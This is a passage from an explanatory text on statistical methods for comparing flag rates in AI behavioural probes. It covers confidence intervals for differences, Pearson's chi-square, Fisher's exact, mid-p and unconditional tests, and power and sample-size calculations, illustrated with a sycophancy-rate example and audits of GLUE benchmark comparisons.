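Agresti and Caffo (2000), in *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions*, proposed a method simple enough for an introductory course. The tester adds one "yes" and one "no" to each arm, then computes a Wald interval for the difference. In the running example, the adjusted counts are 31 of 302 and 43 of 302. The difference is 3.97 points with a standard error of 2.66, which gives an interval of −1.2 to +9.2.

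The adjustment greatly improves coverage in small samples. With 10 observations per group, Agresti and Caffo found that the Wald interval's coverage was below 93% for 88% of all pairs of true rates, compared with 1% for the adjusted interval and 7% for Newcombe's. The adjusted interval tends to be slightly too wide when both rates are near 0% or 100%. Agresti and Caffo know of no simple theoretical reason why it works, except that it resembles a Bayesian interval with flat priors, which has the same centre.

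The Bayesian version starts from the posterior distribution of each rate. With flat priors, these are Beta(31, 271) before and Beta(43, 259) after. The tester draws a random value from each, subtracts the first from the second, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of these differences, here −1.2 to +9.2 points. Bowyer and colleagues' example code takes 2,000 draws, which leaves an error of roughly 0.2 points in each limit, but the error is negligible with 100,000 draws.

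The same draws also give the probability that the rate rose, which is the share of draws with a positive difference. In the running example it is about 93%. The interval still includes zero because nearly 7% of the draws are zero or negative, and it would exclude zero only if fewer than 2.5% were. The 93% depends on the priors. Under independent flat priors, a jump from 10% to 80% is as plausible as a move from 10% to 14%, and the possibility that the retraining changed nothing has probability zero. A tester who expects most retraining to have little effect should be less than 93% sure that the rate rose.

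| Method | 30 to 42 flags | 3 to 9 flags | 0 to 0 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −1.2 to +9.2 | −0.2 to +4.2 | 0 to 0 |
| Newcombe | −1.2 to +9.3 | −0.4 to +4.7 | −1.3 to +1.3 |
| Agresti–Caffo | −1.2 to +9.2 | −0.4 to +4.4 | −0.9 to +0.9 |
| Bayesian, flat priors | −1.2 to +9.2 | −0.3 to +4.5 | −1.0 to +1.0 |

The table gives the intervals in percentage points, with 300 judgments in each arm. At rates of 10% or more, the choice of interval hardly matters except in borderline cases. With 30 flags in one arm and 46 in the other, for example, the Wald interval just excludes zero, while the Newcombe and Agresti–Caffo intervals just include it.

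In a set of antibiotic trials, the choice of interval method rarely changed the conclusion. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* recalculated the results of trials that aimed to show that one antibiotic treatment was not much worse than another. The median interval was 13.0 percentage points wide with the Wald method, 13.3 with Agresti–Caffo and 13.6 with Newcombe. Of 216 comparisons, 170 met the trials' criterion with Wald and 165 with Newcombe.

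### The simulation with two models

Bowyer and colleagues extended their simulation to the difference between two independent models. They used the same sample sizes and again drew both true rates uniformly. The Wald interval's coverage was far too low in the smallest samples, while the Bayesian interval's coverage was close to its target at every size. They recommend the Bayesian interval for small datasets.

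This is good evidence against the Wald interval for tests with 10 or 30 items, but it doesn't show that the Bayesian interval is better than Newcombe's, because the simulation left Newcombe's method out. A footnote calls it a better frequentist method than Wald but says common software libraries lack it. That is a weak reason to avoid it, since the formula needs only the two Wilson intervals and a square root.

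The simulated models' rates are drawn uniformly at random, so two of them are 33 points apart on average, whereas two versions of one model in a behavioural probe often differ by only a few points. Agresti and Caffo warn that averages over all pairs of rates can hide poor performance for some of them, and that small differences are often the ones that matter in practice.

For a probe with 300 judgments per arm, Newcombe's interval is a sensible default. It needs no prior or random draws, and it uses the Wilson intervals that the tester should be reporting anyway.

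### Points, ratios and odds ratios

A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 50% to 52% are both increases of 2 percentage points, or 20 more flagged answers per thousand. But the first makes the behaviour three times as common, while the second makes it only slightly more common.

The ratio of the two rates captures this. The odds ratio does too, but it compares odds instead of rates. The odds are the number of "yes" judgments for every "no", so a rate of 3% has odds of 3/97.

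| Change, 300 judgments per arm | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 2 points (−0.4 to +4.7) | 3.0 (0.8 to 11) | 3.06 |
| 10% to 14% | 4 points (−1.2 to +9.3) | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.2) | 1.47 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 points (−6.0 to +9.9) | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.22) | 1.08 |

The intervals for the differences are Newcombe's. Those for the ratios come from the usual large-sample formula, which works on the logarithm of the ratio. With *x*₁ and *x*₂ flags in the two arms, the standard error of the logarithm is

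√( 1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂ )

The tester sets the limits 1.96 of these standard errors above and below the logarithm, then converts them back to ratios. Fagerland and colleagues warn that this interval performs poorly unless the sample is large, so the interval based on 3 and 9 flags is only a rough guide.

The difference in points is the best main result for most probes, because readers can see from it how many more answers will show the behaviour. It should appear with both rates, since "2 points" alone could describe either case above. A ratio is also useful when the base rate is no more than a few percent, as with a rare harmful behaviour whose frequency may have tripled. A ratio alone can mislead, because tripling from 1% has very different consequences from tripling from 0.01%. The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. When flagged answers triple from 1% to 3%, clean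 answers fall from 99% to 97%, a ratio of 0.98.

The odds ratio avoids that last problem, since swapping "yes" and "no" turns 3.06 into 1/3.06. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no data, also produces odds ratios. But readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates. NCSS's software manual *Two Proportions* explains that the two are close when the event is rare. They diverge at higher rates. In Elkins and Chun's framing experiment, the average endorsement rate of the open-source models rose from 29% to 80%, so the ratio of rates was 2.8 but the odds ratio was 9.8. A tester who publishes an odds ratio should print the two rates next to it.

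Ratios of both kinds become very unstable when an arm has few flags. Fagerland and colleagues discuss a trial of adrenaline doses for children in cardiac arrest, in which 7 of 34 children survived for 24 hours on the standard dose and 1 of 34 on a high dose. The published odds ratio for death was 8.6, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 397. Newcombe's interval for the difference in survival is 2 to 34 percentage points, which is wide but still interpretable. If one arm has no flags, the ratio is zero or undefined, but the difference still has a usable interval.

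## Choosing between the chi-square test and Fisher's exact test

The p-value of 0.13 quoted earlier for the running example comes from Pearson's chi-square test. Fisher's exact test gives 0.17 for the same counts. The two tests seldom lead to different conclusions when each arm has 30 or more flags, but with only five flags in total, a change can be significant under one test but not the other.

Both tests assume the two arms are independent. If both versions of the model answered the same prompts, McNemar's test, described in a later section, is the right one.

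### Pearson's chi-square test

Both tests start from a two-by-two table, with a row for each arm and a column for each verdict:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| After retraining | 42 | 258 | 300 |
| Total | 72 | 528 | 600 |

Statisticians call the row and column totals the margins. If the retraining changed nothing, the best estimate of the common rate is 72/600, or 12%, so the expected counts in each arm are 36 flagged answers and 264 unflagged ones. Each of the four observed counts differs from its expected count by 6.

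Karl Pearson's statistic, which he published in 1900, squares each deviation, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

χ² = 36/36 + 36/36 + 36/264 + 36/264 = 2.27

The division is needed because a deviation of 6 is more surprising when the expected count is 36 than when it is 264.

This is the same test as a comparison of the two rates with a pooled standard error. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the numbers of flags, *n* the size of each arm and *p̄* the pooled rate, here 12%. Every deviation equals half the difference between the two counts, so

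χ² = [(x₂ − x₁)²/4] × [ 2/(np̄) + 2/(n(1 − p̄)) ] = (x₂ − x₁)² / [ 2np̄(1 − p̄) ]

The z statistic divides the difference in rates by its standard error, calculated as if both arms had the pooled rate:

z = (p̂₂ − p̂₁) / √( 2p̄(1 − p̄)/n )

Squaring *z* and replacing each rate with its count divided by *n* gives the formula for χ². In the running example, *z* is 0.04/0.0265 = 1.51, and its square is 2.27. A normal variable lies more than 1.51 standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, about 13% of the time.

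Pearson would have reported a p-value of 0.52. According to Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, Pearson compared the statistic with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, as if three of the four cells could vary freely. But the expected counts come from the margins, and once the margins are known, any one cell determines the other three, so there is only one degree of freedom, as R. A. Fisher pointed out in 1922. Udny Yule checked this by generating 350 random tables with mechanical devices, and his results agreed with Fisher's.

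If one sample has 30 flags in 300, a second sample of 300 with more flags needs at least 46 for the chi-square test to give p < 0.05. With 46 flags, χ² is 3.86, just above the threshold of 3.84, and the p-value is 0.0495. With 45 flags, the p-value is 0.064.

At 46 flags, the test result is significant, but Newcombe's interval still just includes zero. Bowyer and colleagues treat a test and an interval as equivalent, which is true only if both use the same standard error. When the two conflict, a tester should report both results and call the evidence borderline.

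### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's test calculates the p-value by counting instead of using the normal curve. Suppose the retraining had no effect, and 72 of the 600 answers were going to get a flag whichever arm they were in. Dividing the answers between the arms is then like shuffling 600 cards, 72 of them marked, and dealing them into two piles of 300. The probability that the second pile gets *a* marked cards is

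P(a) = C(300, a) × C(300, 72 − a) / C(600, 72)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The calculation has three steps:

1. Keep both margins fixed. The second arm can then have anything from 0 to 72 flags, which gives 73 possible tables.
2. Find the probability of each table. An even split of 36 and 36 has a probability of 10.0%, and the observed split of 30 and 42 has a probability of 3.2%.
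3. Add the probabilities of all tables that are no more likely than the observed one. These are the tables with 42 or more flags in the second arm, or 30 or fewer. The sum is 0.167.

Yates preferred a different two-sided p-value, which doubles the probability of the tail containing the observed table. The two definitions agree when the arms are the same size, because the distribution is then symmetric, but they can differ a lot when the sizes are even slightly unequal. In one of his examples, the arms have 19 and 21 members, and six of the seven events fall in the smaller arm. Doubling the tail gives 0.067, while adding the probabilities of all tables no more likely than the observed one gives 0.040.

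Fay and Hunsberger (2019) point out in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* that R and SAS calculate the two-sided p-value for Fisher's exact test by adding the probabilities of all tables no more likely than the observed one. Both packages calculate the confidence interval for the odds ratio by a different method, so the p-value and the interval can contradict each other. This is a good reason to keep the arms the same size, or to state which definition of the two-sided p-value was used.

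### Why Fisher's test rejects too rarely

Fisher's test guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5%, but the actual rate is usually lower. With five flags in total, the possible splits are 5–0, 4–1, 3–2 and their mirror images, with p-values of 0.061, 0.37 and 1. None is below 0.05, so the test can't give a significant result. With six flags, only a 6–0 split is significant, and it occurs by chance 3.0% of the time. With seven, only 7–0 is significant, and it occurs by chance 1.5% of the time.

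Fisher's exact test limits the false positive rate to 5% separately for each possible total number of flags. Flags come in whole numbers, so the possible p-values have gaps between them and hardly ever include exactly 0.05. The false positive rate at each total is therefore usually below 5%, and the unused part can't be carried over to another total. If the true flag rate is 1% in both arms of 300, Fisher's test gives a false positive in only about 1.2% of comparisons, compared with 4.6% for Pearson's chi-square test. At a true flag rate of 10%, the false positive rate for Fisher's test rises to between 3% and 4%.

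Joseph Berkson published similar calculations in 1978, which Yates reproduces. They use one-sided tests with a threshold of 5%. With 100 observations per group and a true rate of 20% in both groups, Pearson's chi-square test rejected 4.97% of the time and Fisher's 3.50%. With 200 per group and a rate of 50%, the figures were 4.94% and 4.00%.

A lower false positive rate reduces power. Because of the gaps between possible p-values, a larger sample can even have less power than a smaller one. Fay and Hunsberger give the example of a one-sided test at the 2.5% level with four observations in each group. The result is significant only if every observation in one group is a success and every observation in the other is a failure. This is still true after adding a fifth observation to one group, so power falls because one more observation has to fit the pattern.

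### Yates's correction and the mid-p value

In 1934, when Fisher's calculation was too laborious for most tables, Yates proposed approximating it by subtracting half a unit from the size of each deviation before squaring. In the running example, the deviation of 6 becomes 5.5, χ² falls from 2.27 to 1.91, and the p-value rises to 0.167, which matches Fisher's to three decimal places.

The half unit is needed because counts are whole numbers and the normal curve is continuous. In a bar chart of Fisher's distribution, the bar for 42 flags covers the range from 41.5 to 42.5. The area under the curve from 41.5 upwards therefore approximates the probability of 42 or more flags. This starting point is 5.5 above the expected count of 36.

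Computers have made the approximation unnecessary. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina (2007), in *Tests for 2 x 2 Tables in Clinical Trials*, compared five tests and found Yates's correction always inferior to Fisher's test. Some software still applies the correction by default. The blog post *Against the systematic use of Fisher's exact test* (2010) works through a table of 26 observations in R. The standard chi-square command gives a p-value of 0.112, close to Fisher's 0.111, and the user has to turn the correction off to get 0.047. A tester who gets 0.167 for the running example from a "chi-square test" has probably used the corrected version without realising it.

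The mid-p value is a more useful modification. It adds half the probability of the observed table to the full probability of the more extreme ones, then doubles the sum for a two-sided test. With equal arms, this equals Fisher's p-value minus the probability of the observed table. For 30 and 42 flags it is 0.167 − 0.032 = 0.134, very close to Pearson's 0.132. The mid-p test does not guarantee that the false positive rate stays below 5%, but Lydersen (2018), in *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables*, describes the violations as usually not serious.

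If the first arm has 30 flags, the second needs at least 46 for a significant difference under Pearson's chi-square test, 47 under the mid-p test and 48 under Fisher's exact test. At a base rate of 10%, the choice of test therefore matters only for a few borderline counts.

### Rare behaviours and the expected-count rule

Yates observed that the gaps between the tests depend mainly on the smallest expected count, not on the number of observations. A probe with 300 judgments in each arm is still a small sample if hardly any of them are flags:

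| Flags in each arm of 300 | Pearson | Mid-p | Fisher | Yates's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.124 | 0.132 |
| 5 and 0 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| 6 and 0 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.068 | 0.075 |
| 42 and 30 | 0.132 | 0.134 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

When one arm has five flags and the other has none, Pearson's chi-square test gives a clearly significant result but Fisher's exact test does not. With four flags and none, Fisher's p-value is nearly three times Pearson's.

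Textbooks require all expected counts to be at least 5 for Pearson's test and recommend Fisher's test otherwise. They usually credit the rule to William Cochran, who wrote in the 1950s that no expected count should be below 1 and no more than 20% of them below 5. One cell is 25% of a two-by-two table, so all four expected counts must be at least 5. Cochran called the number 5 arbitrary, and Yates traces it to Fisher's 1925 textbook.

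With equal arms, the expected number of flags in each arm is half the total, so the rule requires at least 10 flagged and 10 unflagged answers overall. For arms of 300, the average rate must be between about 1.7% and 98.3%. The running example easily meets the rule, with a smallest expected count of 36. The first four rows of the table fail it, with expected counts of 2 to 4.

Evidence suggests that Cochran's rule is stricter than necessary. In 2007 Ian Campbell compared the false positive rates of seven two-sided tests. He recommended a slightly modified chi-square test when every expected count is at least 1, and Fisher's test otherwise. The modification, proposed by Egon Pearson, multiplies χ² by (N − 1)/N, where N is the total number of observations. Campbell found that this policy had more power than Cochran's. Busing, Weaver and Dubois (2016), in *2 × 2 Tables*, support the modified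 test and note that it equals the Mantel–Haenszel statistic for a single table, which common software calculates.

For a probe with 600 judgments, the alteration has almost no effect, since it only multiplies χ² by 599/600. The looser threshold matters more because it allows a chi-square test with only two flags in total. Under Campbell's policy, four flags in one arm and none in the other would be significant (p = 0.045). The false positive rate of 4.6% at a true rate of 1% suggests that the policy is acceptable on average. But if there are exactly four flags and the true rate is the same in both arms, all four will land in the same arm about 12% of the time.

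### The tests of Barnard and Boschloo

George Barnard proposed in 1945 that the test should not treat the total number of successes (here, flags) as fixed. His example had three observations in each group, with three successes in one and none in the other. Fisher's method gives this table a one-sided p-value of 1/20. But if both groups have the same true rate *p*, the probability of the table is *p*³(1 − *p*)³, which is at most 1/64.

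Statisticians call tests of this type unconditional exact tests. They work as follows:

1. Choose a statistic that ranks all possible tables from least to most extreme.
2. Assume a common true rate, and use the binomial formula to add up the probabilities of all tables at least as extreme as the observed one.
3. Repeat this for every possible common rate, and take the largest sum as the p-value.

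Taking the largest sum keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% whatever the true rate is. Because this limit applies to all totals together, the test's false positive rate can get closer to 5% than Fisher's can.

Barnard's own version builds the ranking one step at a time, starting with the most extreme table and adding whichever keeps the p-value lowest. Fay and Hunsberger warn that some people call any unconditional exact test "Barnard's test", so a tester should also name the statistic. A common choice is the pooled *z*, which ranks tables in the same order as Pearson's χ². R. D. Boschloo's 1970 test uses Fisher's p-value as the statistic. Because Fisher's test already keeps the error below the limit for every total, Boschloo's p-value is never larger than Fisher's, and Boschloo's test is always at least as powerful.

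The choice of statistic can decide whether a result is significant. For five flagged answers against none in arms of 300, the pooled *z* gives an unconditional p-value of about 0.025, but Boschloo's test gives about 0.055. Boschloo's p-value is the maximum over all possible common rates, and here the maximum occurs at 50%, which is far too high for a behaviour seen in 5 of 600 answers. Berger and Boos's procedure avoids this by searching only a very wide confidence interval for the common rate, then adding the interval's small error allowance to the p-value. If the search stops at a common rate of 3%, Boschloo's p-value falls to about 0.04. In one of Lydersen's examples, the procedure lowers an unconditional p-value from 0.082 to 0.0499.

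Unconditional exact tests can have much more power than Fisher's test when events are rare. Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025) calculated exact power for one-sided tests at the 2.5% level in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*. With 150 people per group and true rates of 1% and 7%, Fisher's test had 70% power and the unconditional tests had 79% to 80%. With rates of 30% and 46%, Fisher's test had 79% power and the unconditional tests had 82%. Averaged over all pairs of rates, the difference in power between Fisher's test and their best alternative fell from 9.8 percentage points with 10 people per group to 1.1 points with 150.

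As an alternative, they propose a new test that uses an optimisation program to choose the set of significant tables with the highest average power. They recommend it for up to about 300 participants in total, where the computation takes about two hours. A probe with 600 judgments exceeds that limit. For larger samples, they consider the mid-p test the best option if a slight excess of false positives is acceptable.

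Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake, in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables* (2009), reached a similar conclusion. They recommend wider use of unconditional tests and the mid-p test, which give about the same results, and say that the traditional Fisher's test "should practically never be used". They argue that its one advantage over unconditional tests, easier computation, disappeared when software for those tests became available. For the adrenaline trial described in the previous section, Lydersen reports a p-value of 0.054 from Fisher's test and 0.028 from an unconditional test. The unconditional result agrees with Newcombe's interval, which excludes zero.

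Fisher's test is still used despite advice against it. In July 2026, Baas and colleagues searched a large registry of clinical trials and found the test in about 2,300 analyses, or 25% to 30% of those comparing two groups on binary or categorical outcomes.

### The dispute over fixed margins

Yates defended Fisher's test in 1984 against 40 years of criticism. He argued that the total number of events gives almost no information about whether two rates differ, but does show how informative the data are. He concluded that a p-value should compare the observed table only with others that have the same total.

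He illustrated this with a bet. A dealer shuffles two packs of cards and deals five cards from each, and the players bet on whether the first hand has at least three more red cards than the second. The probability of this is about 5%. The dealer then mixes the ten cards and shows them to the players, who can count the red cards but can't tell which hand each came from. If five are red, the probability rises to about 9%, and if only two are red, a difference of three is impossible. A player who ignores the count will lose money to one who uses it.

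Yates also argued from medical experiments in which researchers assign people to groups at random. If a vaccine has no effect, the same number of people will fall ill however the researchers assign them, so that total is effectively fixed before the experiment, even though nobody knows it.

Berkson and other critics replied that a 5% test should reject a true null hypothesis about 5% of the time in repeated studies. Researchers who sample from two populations fix the size of each group but not the total number of events, so repeated studies would have different totals. The binomial model supports this view for a behavioural probe, because testers set the number of judgments at 300 per arm and learn the number of flags only afterwards.

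By 1949, Barnard had accepted Fisher's argument and abandoned his own test, although later statisticians revived it. In the published discussion of Yates's paper, he acknowledged that the total number of events gives a little information about the difference between the groups. For a table with three observations per group, he estimated that the split of events between the groups gave almost 14 times as much.

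Both sides accept the same calculations but want to control different error rates. When the true rate is 1% in both arms of 300, Pearson's test gives a false positive 4.6% of the time overall, but 12% of the time if there are four flags in total and 1.5% if there are seven. A laboratory that runs hundreds of probes and wants to limit its false alarms cares about the overall rate. A reader of a single report with four flags has better reason to care about the 12%.

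Yates blamed much of the quarrel on fixed significance thresholds. Berkson had imagined a trial in which a new treatment cured 30 of 35 patients and the current one cured 24 of 35. The one-sided p-value was 0.044 by Pearson's test and 0.077 by Fisher's, and Berkson took the second result as a failure of Fisher's test. Yates answered that 0.077, or one in 13, is still "by no means negligible evidence" for the new treatment. He advised researchers always to publish the actual p-value. This is good advice for probes too, but it doesn't settle which test's p-value to publish. A tester who must decide whether to release a model also still needs a threshold.

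### Which test to use with 300 judgments per arm

If the two arms together have at least 10 flags and at least 10 unflagged answers, testers should use Pearson's test without Yates's correction. At these counts, its false positive rate is close to 5%, and it matches the pooled *z* used in many power calculations. Most probes of common behaviours such as sycophancy meet this condition.

With fewer than 10 flags, the mid-p test is a sensible default. It needs no search over common rates, and its false positive rate at a true rate of 1% is about 3%, between those of Fisher's and Pearson's tests. Under this test, five flags against none is significant but four against none is not. If a regulator or customer requires a guarantee that the false positive rate stays below 5%, an unconditional exact test provides it and loses less power than Fisher's. With three or fewer flags in total, none of these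 tests can reach significance, and the upper limit on each rate is more informative than a p-value. When nearly every answer is flagged, the same advice applies to the number of unflagged answers.

Before seeing the results, testers should write down which test they will use, its exact version and the significance threshold. The rule of 10 flags is safe to set in advance because it depends only on the total across both arms. A tester who chooses after seeing five flags in one arm and none in the other can report Pearson's p-value of 0.025 or Fisher's 0.061, whichever supports the conclusion they prefer. If nobody chose the test in advance, testers should report Fisher's p-value alongside any other and claim a significant change only if Fisher's test supports it.

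## How large a shift 300 judgments can detect

A probe's power is its chance of detecting a true change of a given size. Testers can calculate it before they collect any data. The same calculation gives the required sample size, which is the number of judgments per arm needed for a stated power, conventionally 80%. It also gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that a probe of a given size would detect with that power. For 300 judgments per arm and a base rate of 10%, the minimum detectable effect is a rise of 7.9 percentage points, about twice the rise in the running example.

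### The sample-size formula

Two bell curves can represent the possible observed differences between the arms. The first, centred at zero, shows the differences expected if the retraining changed nothing. The second, centred at 4 points, shows the differences expected if the true rate rose from 10% to 14%. With 300 judgments per arm, each curve has a standard deviation of about 2.65 points, which is the standard error of the difference.

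The significance level sets cutoffs at 1.96 standard errors on either side of zero, which is 5.2 points here. The 5% of the first curve beyond these cutoffs is the type I error rate. The part of the second curve below the upper cutoff is the type II error rate. This is most of the curve, because its centre is at 4 points. The remaining 33% is the power.

Extra judgments leave the centres where they are but make both curves narrower, which brings the cutoff closer to zero. Power reaches 80% when the cutoff is 0.84 standard errors below the second curve's centre, because 80% of a normal curve lies above that point. The true difference δ then satisfies

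δ = 1.96 × SE₀ + 0.84 × SE₁

SE₀ is the standard error if both arms have the average rate *p̄*, and SE₁ is the standard error with the two different rates:

SE₀ = √( 2p̄(1 − p̄)/n )

SE₁ = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n )

Both contain 1/√n. Taking that factor out, squaring and solving for *n* gives the number of judgments per arm:

n = [ 1.96√( 2p̄(1 − p̄) ) + 0.84√( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) ]² / δ²

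For rates of 10% and 14%, the two square roots are 0.4596 and 0.4587. The numerator is (0.901 + 0.386)² = 1.656, and dividing by 0.04² gives 1,035 judgments per arm, or 2,070 in total. At that size the standard error is 1.43 points and the cutoff is 2.8 points, which is 1.2 points below the true difference of 4 points.

The two square roots are usually almost equal, which allows a shorter version:

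n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Here 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The difference appears squared in the denominator, so detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many judgments.

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the running example needs 1,385 per arm. A one-sided test at the 5% level uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 and needs 815, but it can't establish a fall. Fisher's exact test needs about 1,085 because it rejects less often than Pearson's.

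The formula relies on the normal curve, so the objection that Bowyer and colleagues raise to normal-curve intervals in small samples applies here too. Simulation avoids the problem. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend it as a general method:

1. Choose the true rates, the sample size and the test.
2. Generate many artificial datasets with those rates.
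3. Run the test on each dataset.
4. Count the share that are significant in the right direction. This is the power.

With 10,000 artificial datasets, the random error in the estimated power is about half a percentage point. The method also works for designs with no simple formula, as long as the artificial data have the same structure as the real data.

### What 300 per arm can detect

To find the minimum detectable effect, a tester fixes *n* at 300 and solves the formula for δ. The later rate *p*₂ also depends on δ, so software usually finds the answer by trying successive values. A good first guess is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, which equals about 1.43 times the half-width of its 95% confidence interval.

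| Base rate | Smallest detectable rise | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.6 points (to 6.6%) | none |
| 5% | 6.2 points (to 11.2%) | 3.9 points (to 1.1%) |
| 10% | 7.9 points (to 17.9%) | 5.9 points (to 4.1%) |
| 20% | 9.9 points (to 29.9%) | 8.3 points (to 11.7%) |
| 50% | 11.3 points (to 61.3%) | 11.3 points (to 38.7%) |

The figures are for 300 independent judgments in each arm, a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 80% power. Swapping "yes" and "no" extends the figures to base rates above 50%, because a fall from 90% is equivalent to a rise from 10%.

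When the base rate is below 50%, a fall is easier to detect than a rise of the same size, because the new model's measured rate varies less after a fall. But at a base rate of 2%, even eliminating the behaviour would not give 80% power. The old model would have six flags on average and the new model none, and the mid-p test gives a significant result only if the old model has at least five, which happens about 72% of the time. If the old model never shows a behaviour, the new one must show it in about 2.2% of answers for the same test to have 80% power.

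The minimum detectable effect is larger than the smallest observed difference that counts as significant. With 30 flags in the first arm, an observed rise of 5.3 points is significant, although the minimum detectable effect is 7.9 points. A true rise of 5.3 points would be significant only about half the time, because the observed rise would fall below the cutoff about as often as above it. So an observed difference smaller than the minimum detectable effect isn't necessarily noise.

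The attempt to make Qwen3-4B less sycophantic tested both versions of the model on the same 504 problems. If the two sets of answers were independent, the test could reliably detect only falls of about 8.8 points, nearly twice the observed 4.6. A paired analysis can detect smaller shifts because both versions answered the same problems, but clusters of similar prompts make small shifts harder to detect.

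### Why rare behaviours need fewer judgments

The same 3-point rise takes over seven times as many judgments to detect from a base rate of 50% as from 2%:

| True change | Sum of the two variances | Judgments per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 5% | 0.067 | 590 |
| 5% to 8% | 0.121 | 1,060 |
| 10% to 13% | 0.203 | 1,770 |
| 20% to 23% | 0.337 | 2,940 |
| 50% to 53% | 0.499 | 4,360 |

The middle column is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), the variance of one judgment before the change plus the variance of one after it. The required number is almost exactly proportional to this sum, because δ is the same in every row.

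A model with a true rate of 2% gives about 6 flags in 300 answers, with a standard deviation of 2.4. A model with a true rate of 50% gives about 150, with a standard deviation of 8.7. A rise of 3 percentage points adds 9 flags in both cases, which is nearly four standard deviations for the first model but only about one for the second, so the rise is much easier to detect in the first.

A given relative change takes more judgments to detect when the behaviour is rarer. Detecting a doubling takes about 200 judgments per arm from a base rate of 10%, 1,140 from 2% and 2,320 from 1%. With 300 per arm, a behaviour that occurs in 2% of answers must become more than three times as common before the probe has 80% power to detect the change. Testers who worry about rare but serious harms often care about a doubling, so they shouldn't take reassurance from the small absolute change of 4.6 points in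 the earlier table.

### One arm against a fixed value

Some probes compare a model with a number that has no sampling error, such as a company rule that at most 10% of answers may be sycophantic. Only one arm then contributes random error. With *p*₀ for the fixed value and *p*₁ for the model's true rate, the formula becomes

n = [ 1.96√( p₀(1 − p₀) ) + 0.84√( p₁(1 − p₁) ) ]² / δ²

A tester needs about 484 judgments to detect a true rate of 14% against a fixed limit of 10%. Comparing two arms with those rates would take 2,070 judgments in total, more than four times as many, because the second arm roughly doubles the variance and also has to be collected. With 300 judgments, the smallest detectable rise above a fixed 10% is 5.1 points, compared with 7.9 points for two arms of 300 each. The power to detect a true rate of 14% is 62% with the fixed limit and 33% with two arms.

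Testing against a fixed baseline requires fewer judgments, but it is valid only if the baseline has no sampling error. Suppose a tester finds 42 flags in 300 judgments and compares that rate with a baseline of 10%. If the baseline is fixed, the p-value is 0.02. If it came from 30 flags in an earlier 300 judgments, it has about as much random error as the new rate, and the correct p-value is 0.13. A tester who routinely treats an estimated baseline as fixed, with samples of equal size, will report a change in about 17% of comparisons where nothing changed, instead of 5%.

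A limit can also put the burden of proof on the model's developer. Suppose a release rule requires the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval to be below 15%. With 300 judgments, the model passes with 32 or fewer flags. A model with a true rate of 10%, well below the limit, would pass only about 70% of the time. Making such a model pass more reliably requires more judgments or a looser rule.

### A large stored baseline

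Laboratories often have many old judgments of an earlier model and can afford only a few hundred new ones. A larger stored baseline reduces the old arm's contribution to the variance of the difference but does nothing to the new arm's. If the two rates are similar, arms of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ are worth about as much as two equal arms of size

2 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

which is the harmonic mean of the two sizes. A baseline of 3,000 and a new arm of 300 are worth two arms of about 545. Even an infinite baseline would only be worth two arms of 600.

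| Stored judgments | New judgments | Smallest detectable rise from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 7.9 points |
| 600 | 300 | 6.6 points |
| 1,200 | 300 | 5.9 points |
| 3,000 | 300 | 5.5 points |
| rate known exactly | 300 | 5.1 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first thousand or so stored judgments. In the running example, with a stored baseline of 300 flags in 3,000, 42 flags in 300 would be significant (p = 0.03). The power to detect a true rise from 10% to 14% would be 57%, still well short of 80%.

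Stored judgments are only useful if the testers collected them in the same way as the new ones. A different judge model, system prompt or mix of prompts can shift the rate by several points, and a larger baseline makes such a shift more likely to look significant. Reusing a baseline also carries its error into every comparison. If the stored rate is a point too low, every new model will look a point worse than it is.

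If no judgments have been collected yet, splitting them equally between the two arms is close to the best choice. Splitting 600 judgments into arms of 500 and 100 gives only as much power as two arms of 167.

### What audits have found

Researchers have applied these calculations to published comparisons of language models. Most of these comparisons test the models' abilities, but the arithmetic is the same for any yes-or-no outcome.

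In 2020, Card and colleagues examined GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that was then a standard measure of progress. They estimated the minimum detectable effect for each test and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result:

| Test | Items | Minimum detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
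| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 points | 3.89 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 points | 1.31 points |

On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed gain was well below what the test could reliably detect. The best model on WNLI was already right on 94.5% of items, so a new model would have needed a nearly perfect score to show a detectable gain. On the larger tests, typical gains were above the minimum detectable size.

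Few of the papers reported a significance test on these results, so Card and colleagues predicted what the tests would have shown. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. These figures are rough because the researchers had to predict how often each pair of models agreed on the same item. But they predicted each gain from the results of other comparisons, instead of assuming that the reported gain was the true one.

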